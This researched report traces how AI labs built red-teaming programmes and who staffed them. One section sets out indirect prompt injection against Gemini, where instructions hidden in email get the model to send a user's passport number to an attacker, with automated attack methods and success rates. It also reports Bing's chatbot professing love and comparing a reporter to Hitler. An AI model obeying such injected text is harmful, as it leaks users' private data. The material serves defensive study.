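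The first results showed a different limit, as greater access added much more to what evaluators knew than to what they could publish. In October METR reviewed a section of the August Risk Report under older terms, which let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes after Anthropic's comments, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. But those reviewers had seen only the report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, used much deeper access to study how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This time Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from helping other AI developers. METR could still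 publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

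## How did red-teaming become a release step at Google DeepMind?

DeepMind tested its automated red-teaming method of February 2022 on a research chatbot. It had no chatbot on the market, so the test could not delay a release. Perez and colleagues hoped to catch harmful behavior before it reached users, and in a blog post they presented the method as one of many tools, which developers should use alongside manual testing. Seven months later, DeepMind used the method in training another research chatbot, Sparrow.

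### Sparrow and its 23 rules

Sparrow answered questions and could search Google. In September 2022, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues described in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* how they trained it to follow 23 short rules, such as not making threats, not offering financial advice and not claiming to have feelings. They took the rules for harmful language mostly from published research on possible harms. They couldn't derive these from Sparrow's own mistakes, because the model they started with, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, rarely produced anything harmful unless someone provoked it.

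Provoking it was the testers' job:

1. The researchers show a paid tester one rule and ask her to lead the conversation so that Sparrow breaks it.
2. She marks whether it did.
3. The researchers train a rule classifier on these judgments. Given a conversation and a rule, it estimates the probability that Sparrow broke the rule.
4. They train Sparrow by reinforcement learning to produce replies that people prefer and that the classifier considers within the rules.
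5. Testers attack the improved version, and their conversations join the training data.

Anthropic's crowdworkers had decided for themselves what counted as harmful, but each of DeepMind's testers worked on a stated rule, so the researchers could see where the model was weak and collect more attacks on those rules. Within the year, DeepMind was also training Sparrow on questions from a red model, though not yet for a product. Chinchilla had written these questions using the zero-shot method of Perez and colleagues. When the researchers trained only for replies that people preferred, the model broke more rules. Adding adversarial conversations from people and the red model reduced the violations.

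Before answering, the best version of Sparrow drafted eight replies and picked the one with the highest score:

score = *e*^*P* / (*e*^*P* + *e*^*A*) × (*r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *rₙ*)^(1/*n*)

*P* is the reply's preference score, *A* is the average preference score, and each *r* is the estimated probability that the reply keeps a given one of the *n* rules. Suppose there are 23 rules, and a reply has a 99% chance of keeping each of 22 of them and a 1% chance of keeping the last. Its second factor is about 0.81, compared with 0.99 for a reply with a 99% chance of keeping every rule. The riskier reply would still rank higher if people liked it somewhat more, giving it 0.62 on the first factor against 0.5 for an average reply, so the formula discourages breaking a rule but doesn't forbid it.

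Testers got Sparrow to break the rule they were assigned in 8% of conversations. On most rules, Sparrow did far better than Chinchilla with only a prompt, but it showed no such improvement on stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, and medical and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues offer several reasons. Sparrow often found web pages that supported a bad answer, including opinions on forums. The researchers had also collected less data on these rules out of concern for the testers, who could skip any rule that upset them. Protecting testers therefore meant that the model got less practice on some of the most unpleasant material.

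The 8% depends on the testers' own verdicts, since the person who attacked Sparrow also judged the result. The researchers also dropped conversations that testers marked as unsure. Anthropic had found that raters agreed more when it left out the attacker's rating. Glaese and colleagues wrote that the rules would need substantial expansion before real-world use.

### Google's security staff

Google had a separate red team for AI, which grew out of its security department. ZDNET's *Hacking AI?*, drawing on an interview with Daniel Fabian, the head of Google's red teams, says the team started about a year and a half before Google announced it in July 2023, or around early 2022. DeepMind published its automated method at about the same time, well before ChatGPT was released.

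In the report that introduced the team, Fabian and Crisp (2023), in *Why Red Teams Play a Central Role in Helping Organizations Secure AI*, list six kinds of attack:

- prompt attacks, which use the wording of a request to make a model do something its developer didn't intend
- training data extraction, or getting a model to reproduce private text it learned from
- backdooring, or secretly altering a model so that it misbehaves on a particular cue
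- adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that cause a wrong answer
- data poisoning, or tampering with the material a model learns from
- exfiltration, or stealing the model itself

DeepMind's researchers had also looked for leaked training text, and prompt attacks are close to what Sparrow's testers did. The other four attacks would be familiar to anyone who protects a company's computers, and a tester can't do most of them by chatting. The report also had a different purpose. SiliconANGLE's *How Google's AI Red Team is shaping the future of cybersecurity* (2023) links it to the Secure AI Framework, Google's advice to companies on protecting their AI systems from hackers.

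Fabian said in an interview published by Google Cloud that the team imitates particular attackers, from governments to criminals. In Security Boulevard's *Google Launches Red Team to Secure AI Systems Against Attacks* (2023), he describes it as closely aligned with Google's traditional red teams but with the AI expertise that complex attacks require. Security red teams usually copy what real intruders have done, but Fabian told The Register that there wasn't much information about real attacks on machine learning. His team presumably had to invent more of its attacks.

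### Two lines in one company

In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, to form Google DeepMind, which went on to build Gemini. Researchers who had attacked chatbots as an experiment now worked in the same organization as the people who made Google's most important AI product. Glaese and colleagues mention that the developers of LaMDA, Google's older chatbot, had also collected adversarial conversations and used them to train classifiers and evaluate the model.

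There is only indirect evidence of how Google's security and research work on red-teaming came together. In October 2023, Google DeepMind told the organizers of Britain's AI Safety Summit that it used red-teaming to assess risk, according to AGORA's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Google DeepMind)*, a machine-generated summary that no editor had yet checked. Google's *Adversarial Testing for Generative AI*, a guide for developers, recommends both the announcement of the AI Red Team and DeepMind's 2022 paper as further reading. This suggests that someone at Google thought of the two as one subject, but not that the teams worked together. Better evidence comes from 2025, when a security team inside Google DeepMind published an automated system for attacking Gemini.

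In 2025, answering criticism of its safety reports, Google said that every model goes through "adversarial red teaming" before a public launch, according to an article reposted by CryptoRank. Google says that its trust and safety teams and external raters red-team the Gemini app. The AI Agent Index, an independent catalog of AI agents, notes that Google doesn't name those raters. Google (2026) describes a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind that approves each model release. Applications built on the models have launch reviews too.

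### Choosing who attacks and who judges

Two of Sparrow's developers, Laura Weidinger and John Mellor, later led a more elaborate version of its testing. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) wanted to fix two weaknesses of earlier red-teaming: testers left to themselves tend to repeat the easiest attacks, and raters disagree about the results.

To spread the attacks out, a program wrote each tester's instructions by filling in a template. It specified up to five things:

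- the rule to break
- how aggressive to be
- the kind of use to imitate, such as searching for information
- a topic, which the tester chose before starting
- for hate speech and stereotypes, the group to target, such as women of a particular ethnicity

The researchers matched raters to the type of harm to improve the ratings. Medical professionals judged conversations about medicine, fact-checkers judged those about public affairs, and members of the targeted group judged most of the hateful ones. Two people rated each conversation on a four-point scale and explained why. If their ratings differed by two or more points, a third person read both explanations and gave another rating. The researchers kept all three ratings in the data, so averaging didn't hide minority views.

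In January 2024, 225 people held 8,360 conversations with an unnamed Google model. The conversations averaged about 16 turns, far more than Anthropic's. The researchers paid by time rather than by the piece, so rushing didn't earn anyone more.

Weidinger and colleagues report that matching made the ratings more sensitive to harm, and that the detailed instructions gave them more information for the same cost. To compare coverage, they sampled conversations from their own red-teaming, Anthropic's crowdworkers, the DEF CON event, and real users who had reported a bad reply, then sorted them into 20 groups by subject. They conclude from a map of these conversations that their own covered the intended area well without bunching. But about 56% of their own fell into three groups (gender bias, racism and medicine), mostly because of the instructions.

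The largest group of user complaints was advice and recommendations, with 954 of 3,165 conversations, followed by images and software, with 426. Of the 3,976 conversations sampled from STAR, 52 fell into the first group and none into the second. The researchers set out to test for social harms, so this doesn't count against their method, but a developer who relied on it alone would miss much of what users complain about.

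### Instructions hidden in email

Gemini's ability to read email and calendars exposed it to prompt injection, for instance through instructions in a stranger's email. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* that even a model that never writes anything offensive could obey such an email, because an order to forward a message looks legitimate.

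Google DeepMind's staff found the first successful attacks by hand. They then gave up on doing it all that way, because the model's replies varied from one attempt to the next and new versions kept arriving. The automated system starts with invented conversations in which a user has mentioned something private, such as a passport number. The attacker must write one text that works across many such conversations without knowing what is in them. Formally, it looks for the text *x* that maximizes

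E[*A*(*M*(*u*, *d*, *x*), *d*)]

where *u* is the user's request, *d* is the private information, *M* is Gemini's response to everything it has read, and *A* is 1 if Gemini sends *d* to the attacker and 0 if it doesn't. The average is over many requests and secrets. Checking *A* is a matter of comparing text, so this system avoids most of the false alarms that troubled the 2022 classifier.

As with other automated injections, knowing only whether an attack worked gives the attacker little to learn from, so the researchers tried three methods that use more detailed feedback. Tree search writes variations on an attack and keeps those that bring Gemini's response closest to the desired action, compared letter by letter. In the actor–critic method, one model proposes an attack and another suggests improvements, guided by the estimated probability that Gemini will comply. Beam search adds random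 text to a plain request and keeps whatever raises that probability. Against a Gemini 2.0 with no defenses, at least one of the three succeeded on more than 70% of test conversations in every setting, and a highly successful attack cost less than $10 to find.

The researchers gave these attacks as examples to a language model, which generated thousands more. They paired each attack with a safe response, in which Gemini does what the user asked and ignores the intruder, and trained Gemini 2.5 on the pairs. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool. The table gives the share of test conversations in which the best attack of each kind obtained a passport number.

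| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor–critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average fall is about 47 percentage points, but training nearly eliminated attacks made of random text and hardly affected tree search on the unfamiliar tool. Shi and colleagues suggest that Gemini 2.5's greater ability may have made it more vulnerable here, since a model that follows instructions better can also be easier to hijack.

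The researchers also tested Gemini 2.5 with attacks they had developed against Gemini 2.0. These succeeded 18% of the time, down from 92%. If they had stopped there, they write, they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness.

A much simpler defense, a warning in the prompt after the untrusted text telling Gemini not to reveal private information, did better in the worst case. With the warning, tree search on the calendar succeeded 10.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% against Gemini 2.5. Most of the protection in that case came from the warning. The warning is awkward to use in a product, though, because people sometimes want an assistant to pass on private details, for instance to book a flight. All these tests were run on the model alone, without the other safeguards in Google's products.

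Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) describes automated red-teaming as a core part of the company's security strategy. The system runs continuously against past, current and future versions of Gemini, so by 2025 a form of the 2022 idea had become part of making a commercial model. But Shi and colleagues say they did not influence Google's choice of the final version of Gemini 2.5 beyond its normal selection process. Their work changed the model through its training data, and others made the decision to launch it.

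### Late cards and thin ones

Outsiders had trouble checking any of this in the spring of 2025. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March without a model card, the document other companies call a system card. Fortune (2025) compared this with Google's promises at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, which included publishing its models' capabilities and limitations and being open about its risk assessments. A Google DeepMind spokesperson replied on April 2 that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", but Google had still not published the card a week later.

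When Google did publish a report, Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, called the documentation "meager" and part of a race to the bottom on safety. Google answered that it red-teams every model before launch, which didn't address his complaint about how little outsiders could see.

Google DeepMind now publishes model cards regularly. Its index, *Model cards*, has 28 entries for Gemini alone, though none for Gemini 2.0 Pro, which Google released only as an experimental model. The cards can still be thin. *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, the card for a February 2026 model, refers readers to an earlier model's card for the evaluation method. It reports results from automated tests but none from red-teaming, and gives them as changes from a previous model, so a two-point improvement could mean that failures fell from 3% to 1% or from 40% to 38%.

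### Gemini 4 Argon

Google treated its next flagship more cautiously. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, announced it on September 30 as a model for coding, office work and cyber defense. Google first gave it, without the usual restrictions on hacking, to selected security specialists in its Fairwind Program so that they could use it to find and fix flaws. According to Free Press Journal's *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*, internal and external red teams had tested the safeguards against misuse, and Google planned to refine those safeguards using the early users' feedback. Google was also taking part in the US government's voluntary scheme for access to models before release.

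Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) followed in October. It has sections on independent testing for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and another on how well the safeguards resist jailbreaks. Much of it concerns capability tests under Google's Frontier Safety Framework, a set of rules comparable to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Google could not rule out that Argon, without safeguards, was approaching the levels at which it would significantly help cyberattackers or people seeking to cause biological harm.

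In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the length of the report, which has 217 pages compared with 14 for the model card, but he found it frustrating to read and often couldn't tell what a score meant. He also accused Google of comparing Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and Gemini 3.1 Pro on others so that Argon always came out ahead. Google gave few details of its safeguards, which he attributed to trade secrecy. Google says in the report that it expanded its reporting because capabilities are advancing quickly and the public is owed more transparency.

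The model card says that the red-teaming results "satisfied required launch thresholds". A threshold implies that a model can fail, which makes this a release step in a stricter sense than testing that only produces training data. But the phrase does not show how high the thresholds were or how close Argon came to missing them, and it did not reassure thezvi.

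## Who built these programs, and did methods move with people?

A hire can explain how a laboratory began a kind of testing only if the person arrived before that testing started. A later hire may still explain how the practice developed. Anthropic's crowdworkers started in November 2021, and OpenAI's outside testers for DALL-E 2 and DeepMind's automated method both date from February 2022.

Six people have left enough of a record to try this on, most of it in their own words.

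| Person | Earlier post | Move | Earlier work closest to red-teaming | What the new employer then did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving | OpenAI | To DeepMind, before February 2022 | Methods for people to judge AI systems that argue with each other | Automated red-teaming, from February 2022 |
| Deep Ganguli | Stanford University | To Anthropic, apparently by November 2021 | A paper on the social impact of language models | Red-teaming by crowdworkers, from November 2021 |
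| Ethan Perez | New York University, with time at DeepMind | To Anthropic, 2022 | DeepMind's automated red-teaming paper | Tests written by language models, December 2022 |
| Logan Graham | The British prime minister's office | To Anthropic, November 2022 | A share in a 2020 paper on trustworthy AI | Biosecurity tests, from early 2023 |
| Nicholas Carlini | Google DeepMind | To Anthropic, announced March 2025 | Extracting private training text from models | Continued testing that was already routine |
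| Mikel Rodriguez | MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government | To Google DeepMind, date uncertain | The US Defense Department's AI Red Team | Hard to say without a date |

Only Irving and Ganguli were already at their laboratories when the red-teaming programs there began, and neither was known for red-teaming at the time. The people with the most relevant experience mostly joined later.

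### Ethan Perez at DeepMind

Perez seems the most likely person to have carried a method from one laboratory to another, because his name is on both DeepMind's paper of February 2022 and Anthropic's paper of that August. He was a doctoral student, but his career mixed university and company research. A biography from the research organization FAR.AI, *Ethan Perez*, lists earlier spells at DeepMind, Facebook AI Research, Google, Uber and a research institute in Montreal. He came to AI safety through 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice. According to its profile of him, *Ethan Perez*, he was particularly inspired by debate, a technique in which two AI systems argue and a person decides which has won.

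On December 13, 2021, eight weeks before DeepMind's paper came out, Perez advertised for interns on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. He gave three example projects: training models on more factual and higher-quality text, letting models learn from richer feedback than a single score, and finding tasks at which language models get worse as they get better at predicting text. None of these was red-teaming, and the notice doesn't read as though Perez was a specialist in attacking models who was about to take that work elsewhere.

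"Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models" lists Perez under both DeepMind and New York University, and its other eight authors under DeepMind alone. Perez probably brought something with him, since the paper's classifier was trained on Facebook's BAD conversations and he had spent time at the laboratory that collected them. But Facebook had published the data, so DeepMind could have used it without him. DeepMind supplied Gopher. A student could have had the idea at a university, but would have struggled to put half a million questions to a model of that size there. The method seems to have taken shape inside DeepMind, with a visitor as its main author.

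### Perez at Anthropic

Perez can't have started Anthropic's manual red-teaming program. He joined in 2022, though the month is unclear, and Anthropic's crowdworkers had already been attacking its models for some weeks by mid-December 2021, when he still described himself as a student. Trazzi's notes to a podcast interview, *Ethan Perez*, also list the DeepMind paper among projects from before he joined.

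The August paper describes who did what in unusual detail. Ganguli and colleagues write that Ganguli and Liane Lovitt led the project, analyzed the data together, and designed and ran the experiments with Jackson Kernion, Amanda Askell, Ben Mann and Jack Clark. Perez and Sam Bowman made "significant contributions to the framing and presentation of the paper". Ganguli and colleagues also thank the staff whose conversations developed the paper's ideas, and name nine in particular, including Bowman but not Perez.

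The paper defines red-teaming to include automated as well as manual methods, and cites DeepMind's paper for this, although Anthropic's own attacks were all manual. It also says that Anthropic plans to compare the success and variety of the two kinds of attack. A colleague who had just published the automated version could easily have prompted both passages, though that is a guess. Even if it's right, he influenced how Anthropic described its program much more than how it ran it.

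His influence on what Anthropic did next is clearer. In December 2022 he was first author on an Anthropic paper on model-written evaluations, in which a language model writes the test questions that crowdworkers would otherwise have written. Researchers describe the behavior they want to measure, the model writes many questions about it, and the tested model's answers show how often it tends toward that behavior. Many of the questions had a yes-or-no answer, so the researchers didn't need the kind of unreliable classifier that had inflated DeepMind's count of offensive replies. However, a model's answers about what it would do may not match what it does. One finding was sycophancy, a model's tendency to repeat back its user's stated opinion. Perez still lists that discovery among his main work, alongside automated red-teaming.

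This is the closest match in the table between a person's earlier work and what his new employer did after he joined. Anthropic collected its attacks by hand until June 2022 and was using language models to write tests by the end of the year. But this is weaker evidence that the method moved with him, because Anthropic's staff had already read the DeepMind paper, which describes the method in enough detail for others to repeat it.

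DeepMind also kept using the method after Perez left. Irving, who led the team there, told Filan (2022), in *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, that later projects ran it in a cycle. Attacking models found possible failures, people judged them, and the researchers trained better classifiers on the judgments before starting again. Two of Perez's co-authors who stayed, Amelia Glaese and Nat McAleese, led the work on Sparrow in September 2022.

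Perez later led Anthropic's adversarial robustness team and worked on Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that the company invited outside testers to break. He probably influenced red-teaming at Anthropic more in those years than in 2022, when he was new there. A person's ideas are usually hardest to distinguish from a company's existing plans just after they join.

### The people Anthropic already had

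Ganguli fits the label "academia" better than Perez does, but his field was different. According to his own page, he took a doctorate in computational neuroscience and was the founding research director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI before joining Anthropic, where he started the societal impacts team. He had also co-written a paper on the capabilities, limitations and social impact of large language models, but nothing on the page suggests that he had organized attacks on one.

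He may still have brought scientific habits with him. To account for its most prolific workers, Anthropic used a type of statistical model common in psychology and neuroscience. Such a transfer is easy to overlook because it has nothing to do with red-teaming itself.

The paper is good evidence that nobody arrived with a method ready to use. It lists open questions that include who should red-team and why, what to tell the testers about the models, and what counts as a successful attempt. Someone who had run such a program elsewhere would at least have had provisional answers. Ganguli and colleagues also write that they worked "in isolation", meaning that laboratories had no community in which to compare notes and settle such questions together, though they had read the earlier research, including Facebook's.

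Lovitt interviewed the content-moderation professionals whose advice shaped the protections for Anthropic's testers. According to the paper, they were people its authors knew, or friends of those people. Percy Liang and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, where Ganguli had worked, commented on drafts. Staff brought their contacts with them, and some of the practice came from experts who never had to join the company.

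The red-teaming interface came from Anthropic's system for collecting human feedback, which Kernion and Mann built. Workers who attacked the model chose between two replies, as workers did when Anthropic was training it to be helpful, but they picked the worse one. Red-teaming was a small extension of work Anthropic was already doing, and it didn't need a specialist. The paper's data sheet lists the Societal Impacts and Alignment groups as the dataset's creators and doesn't mention the security team.

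### A shared past at OpenAI

The training method behind both laboratories' programs has a longer history, and some of that work did move with people. Before Irving went to DeepMind, he worked at OpenAI with Paul Christiano and with Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. Irving told Filan that the three had been studying safety methods through thought experiments and small mathematical models. They then wanted to try methods in which people and machines talk a problem through, which required language models. Irving said he continued with similar work at DeepMind.

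By 2022 Anthropic and DeepMind, with Sparrow, were using similar methods. Both turned people's attacks into a reward for retraining the chatbot, whereas Facebook had used them mainly to build a filter. A common origin at OpenAI would explain the similarity, and so would the published papers on reinforcement learning from human feedback. But two of the people involved had worked on that method together, and their experience probably mattered too.

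If so, the person who mattered most at Anthropic was a founder, and a theory about hiring doesn't cover founders. Amodei and his colleagues started a company around work they had already been doing, rather than bringing a practice into an existing one.

Irving also gives a reason for DeepMind's interest in red-teaming that has little to do with products. He saw it as part of a larger plan to let people check AI systems whose reasoning is too long or complicated to follow. He told Filan that debate, in its most general sense, means models that criticize themselves, and he mentioned a version that combined debate with more aggressive red-teaming. The DeepMind paper brought together a researcher who had helped develop debate and a student whom the idea had drawn into the field.

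Irving and Perez were connected less by academia or security than by a shared concern about how to control future AI systems. People with this concern read the same proposals and met at the same few laboratories, so moves between those laboratories are unsurprising. It is also harder to show that any one move caused anything, because people at both laboratories already knew the ideas.

### Logan Graham and the national-security tests

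Graham, who leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, comes closer to passing the test than any of the security specialists. According to his CV on record with the US Congress (Graham 2025), he earned a doctorate in machine learning at Oxford and advised the British prime minister on AI and technology security from July 2020 to July 2022. He joined Anthropic in November 2022. Anthropic began its biosecurity tests around January 2023 and had run nothing like them before.

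His earlier work resembled the new project more in subject than in method. In government he oversaw a biosecurity strategy and a defense AI strategy, which would help someone decide what a dangerous answer from a model might be and whom to ask about it. He lists no testing of models before Anthropic, but he co-authored *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a paper with dozens of authors that recommended red-team exercises among many other things. He is more accurately described as a former government adviser with a doctorate than as an academic or a security professional.

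Graham's CV lists him as head of the Frontier Red Team since November 2022. But on a page written after July 2023, Anthropic said that a former British government official, almost certainly Graham, was leading the frontier-threats work and "is launching a new research team". CVs often give a person's current title for their whole time at a company, which would explain the difference. In that case, he joined first, the biology project followed, and the team grew out of that project.

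According to the CV, he also built the first system for testing whether the most advanced models pose national-security risks. Whether it was the first depends on what counts as a system, because OpenAI began in August 2022, three months before he started at Anthropic, to recruit experts on nuclear, chemical and biological risks to test GPT-4.

Anthropic's August 2022 paper is stronger evidence against the hiring explanation. In it, Ganguli and colleagues suggested asking outside organizations with the right expertise to red-team the models, since crowdworkers couldn't necessarily judge answers about weapons or drugs. Anthropic had therefore identified the problem and a remedy before Graham arrived. His arrival may explain why the company chose weapons as the subject, why it moved so quickly, and why it took the findings to governments. Judging by the dates alone, Anthropic could equally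 have hired him because it had already decided to do this work.

### Carlini, Rodriguez and Ladish

Carlini is known for attacks on machine learning systems, so his work spans academic research and security. He finished his doctorate in 2018 and spent seven years at Google. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) writes that he was leaving because DeepMind's leadership had made it harder to publish research on security and privacy. He planned to spend a year at Anthropic and had also considered taking a university job or founding a nonprofit.

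Carlini joined Anthropic after it had been red-teaming for more than three years, so he could not have started its program. But his ideas had reached the field well before he moved. When Perez and colleagues searched Gopher's replies for leaked training text in 2022, they cited his 2019 and 2021 papers on the subject. Carlini was then at Google Brain, a separate laboratory from DeepMind, so they used his work without having him on the team.

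He moved to Anthropic to influence the design of the most capable models before companies deployed them. Before joining, he spent over twenty hours talking to its staff, from the founders to junior researchers, to find out whether they shared his views on publishing, and he joined because he thought they did. The company's attitude to safety research attracted him, but someone who knew only that a well-known attacker worked at a company that attacked its own models would probably assume he had shaped that attitude.

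Carlini writes that a company doesn't want anything, and that what counts is what its people want and what its procedures make easy or hard. This partly supports the hiring explanation, but his point about procedures also fits his complaint against DeepMind, where he says he admired his colleagues but the rules got in his way.

Rodriguez is the only one of the six who had run an AI red team before he joined a laboratory. At MITRE, he built and led the US Defense Department's AI Red Team and helped create ATLAS, a widely used catalog of attacks on machine learning systems. At Google DeepMind, he leads research in a group that works on securing advanced models. On paper, his career fits the hiring explanation closely. However, Google's own AI Red Team dates from around early 2022 and grew out of the company's existing security department. Rodriguez may have changed Google DeepMind's methods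 a good deal, but showing this would require the date he joined and a comparison of the tests before and after.

Jeffrey Ladish helped build Anthropic's information security team, according to Filan (2024), in *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish*. Such a team normally protects a company's computers, accounts and secrets, and working on it needn't involve red-teaming models. Ganguli and colleagues thank Ladish, among several others, for help and support, but he isn't one of the 36 authors of their paper.

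### Experts without a job offer

Hiring in the ordinary sense plays a smaller part in the account of OpenAI. Lama Ahmad and Pamela Mishkin worked on both the DALL-E 2 document and the 2024 white paper, which gave the staff some continuity. Sandhini Agarwal also co-wrote the white paper, and Alex Beutel led the research on varied automated attacks. Author lists place all four at OpenAI during this work but don't show where they learned to do it, so the lists are not evidence for or against the hiring explanation.

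Forty-one outsiders supplied the knowledge of chemistry, law and nuclear risk that went into GPT-4's tests. OpenAI could pay an expert for a few hours without employing her. Anthropic came to work in a similar way. Graham's CV lists a team of 15 researchers and dozens of outside contractors. So OpenAI and Anthropic got much of their subject knowledge from contractors, where the hiring explanation would predict employees.

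Some of the method moved between the companies through documents. In August 2022 Ganguli and colleagues cited OpenAI's account of the DALL-E 2 testing and contrasted its chosen experts with their own crowdworkers. Within about five months Anthropic was working with biosecurity experts. Anthropic could learn what OpenAI had done without anyone changing employers, but Graham also arrived during those months, so the dates can't separate the influence of OpenAI's account from Graham's.

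### What names and dates can prove

Co-authorship is weak evidence that someone brought a method with them. The section on contributions in Ganguli and colleagues' red-teaming paper suggests that Perez, the eighth author, had a much smaller role than readers might assume from his having led another paper on the subject six months earlier. Many of the other authors built the computing systems or trained the models, so the list is close to a staff directory. Graham's name on the 2020 paper is also weak evidence, because signing a long list of recommendations doesn't mean that a person carried any one of them to a later job. That paper's first author, Miles Brundage, was head of policy research at OpenAI when the company tested DALL-E 2, but this doesn't establish a link between that testing and Anthropic's Frontier Red Team.

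People can also influence research without being named as authors. DeepMind's 2022 study borrowed a question from Carlini, who isn't one of its authors, and Lovitt's interviewees have no author credits.

Dates are better evidence, mainly for ruling things out. They show that Perez, Graham and Carlini did not begin red-teaming at Anthropic. They are much weaker evidence that a new hire brought a method, because a company that had already decided on the method would look for someone to run it. It helps to have a record of the company's intentions from before the person arrived. For expert testing at Anthropic, the August 2022 paper is such a record, and it supports the view that the idea came from the company rather than from a new hire. The paper is less useful for automated testing, because Perez was already there and may have written the relevant lines himself.

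Red-teaming was also practiced at a company that none of the six had joined. Microsoft was red-teaming GPT-4 with its own specialists by October 2022.

Some people also left the laboratories and now look for faults in their work from outside, using skills they learned there. Ladish directs Palisade Research, which studies what attackers could do with AI systems. Beth Barnes, whom Irving had hired at OpenAI to run experiments on debate with human participants, later founded METR, which now has six evaluators inside Anthropic. Irving is now chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, which would surely have tested models without him. He discusses its red-teaming of the most advanced models in The Cognitive Revolution's *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving*.

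## How much did governments and public failures push the labs?

Early red-teaming papers from Facebook and DeepMind both cite the public failure of Microsoft's chatbot Tay. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in 2016 and took it down after hostile users got it to send racist and sexually charged messages to more than 50,000 followers. Perez and colleagues open the 2022 DeepMind paper with Microsoft's admission that it had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". They then use "critical oversights" as their term for failures that human testers don't think to look for.

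Tay is therefore a documented motive at DeepMind, but it doesn't explain the timing, since anyone could have drawn the same lesson almost six years before DeepMind's paper. The paper also gives other reasons. Researchers had shown that language models could repeat private details from their training text, and paying people to write every test limited how many failures they could find. DeepMind had also recently built a very large model and a chatbot on top of it, which is a more likely reason to act in 2022 than an old failure at another company.

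The next famous failure was also Microsoft's. In February 2023 the company added a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology to its search engine, Bing. *Microsoft’s ChatGPT-powered Bing is becoming a pushy pick-up artist* (Pringle, 2023) reported that the chatbot told a married user that he wasn't happy and that it loved him. The two-hour conversation left the user, New York Times columnist Kevin Roose, "deeply unsettled" (Mollman, 2023). The chatbot also compared an Associated Press reporter to Hitler. Microsoft limited each user to 50 exchanges a day and five per session on February 17, and soon raised the limits to 60 and six, the South China Morning Post reported.

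Microsoft blamed long conversations. In *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week, it wrote that after 15 or more questions the model could lose track of what it was answering, and that it sometimes copied the user's tone. Microsoft added that improving such a product "can't be done solely in the lab".

Microsoft's specialists had already attacked both GPT-4 and the finished Bing chatbot, so Bing is a poor example of a scandal that made a company start red-teaming. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) dates the first of these tests, run with OpenAI, to late summer 2022. Either the testers rarely talked to the chatbot long enough to see its odd behavior, or they saw it and nobody considered it serious; Microsoft doesn't say which. Anthropic's crowdworkers, who mostly stopped after four turns, would probably have missed it.

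The change that Microsoft documents as a response to the Bing scandal is the limit on conversation length. It also describes simulated conversations that GPT-4 grades for harmful content, and ongoing attacks by testers from different regions, but doesn't link these to the scandal. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind don't appear to have publicly attributed any change in their red-teaming to Bing. This is only weak evidence that it had no effect, since companies seldom admit that embarrassment changed their minds. But OpenAI's red-teaming campaign for GPT-4 had begun six months before the scandal, so Bing can't have caused it.

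### The White House commitments and Biden's order

In July 2023 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several other companies made eight voluntary commitments at the White House. Red-teaming comes first in the full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies promised internal and external red-teaming, with help from independent domain experts, for all major public releases of new models within scope. They were to pay particular attention to:

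- biological, chemical and radiological risks
- hacking ability
- what a model can do when connected to other systems, including physical ones
- whether a model can copy itself
- societal risks such as bias and discrimination

They also agreed to publish the results of their adversarial testing and to reward outsiders who report weaknesses.

The commitments on particular models covered only those more powerful overall than the industry's current best, with GPT-4, Claude 2 and DALL-E 2 listed among the examples. Read literally, the red-teaming commitment didn't apply to a new model slightly weaker than the leading one, even if millions of people used it. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on the same issues came into force.

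President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 went further. *Executive Order 14110* (2023), published in the Federal Register, defines AI red-teaming as organized testing for weaknesses in an AI system, often in a controlled setting and with the developer's help. These weaknesses include harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behavior, limitations and the potential for misuse. The definition covers more than trying to make a model do what its developer meant to prevent, and it leaves room for tests of what a model can do when it follows instructions.

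The order gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards body, 270 days to write guidelines for red-teaming. It also told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning broadly capable models that could seriously threaten security. Until officials set a new threshold, the reporting requirement covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or more than 10²³ if it was trained mainly on biological sequences.

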